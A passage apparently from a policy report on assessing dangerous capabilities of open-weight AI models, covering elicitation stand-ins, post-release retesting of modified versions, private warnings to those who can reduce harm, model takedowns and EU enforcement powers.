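| Oracle tool | One missing part, such as an encoder or search tool | It omits something useful, or outsiders train the model to use the real tool | A specialist can't solve the task from the oracle's output, or training with a real tool raises the oracle score |
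| Generous scaffold | Better agent software | Someone finds a better design or spends more | The score is still rising at the largest budget, or a second scaffold beats the first |
| Expert help | Several later improvements at once | The expert knows the subject but not the model, or makes too few attempts | The model scores higher alone than with the expert |
| Further training by the assessor | Further training by outsiders | Outsiders have better data or more time | The score is still rising when training stops, or another team beats it |

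### What a new test can still achieve after release

Unlike in the original test, the retrofit exists by the time of a test after release, so the assessor can download it and test it directly. Nobody has to argue about dominance for that retrofit.

If the result is above the threshold, the assessor should first warn the people who can reduce the harm by other means. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can tighten their screening, and maintainers of widely used software can look for the kind of flaw the model has learned to find. The assessor should warn them privately before publishing, since a detailed report on a successful retrofit would also help attackers copy it.

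Sites that host models can remove the dangerous version, and cloud companies can refuse to run it. These steps do not stop a skilled team that already has a copy, but they may stop users who depend on a ready-made download. The developer can hold back parts that would make the problem worse, such as a stronger image encoder or a larger model in the same family. It can also delay its next open release until it repeats the assessment with a wider margin.

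Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says the European Commission can enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose models from 2 August 2026, with requests for information, access to models and recalls. A recall could make a developer take down its official copy of an open-weight model, but copies on other people's computers would remain. A request for information may be more useful, because it could obtain the original stand-in's saved answers and settings, which a back-test needs to find out why the first estimate was too low.
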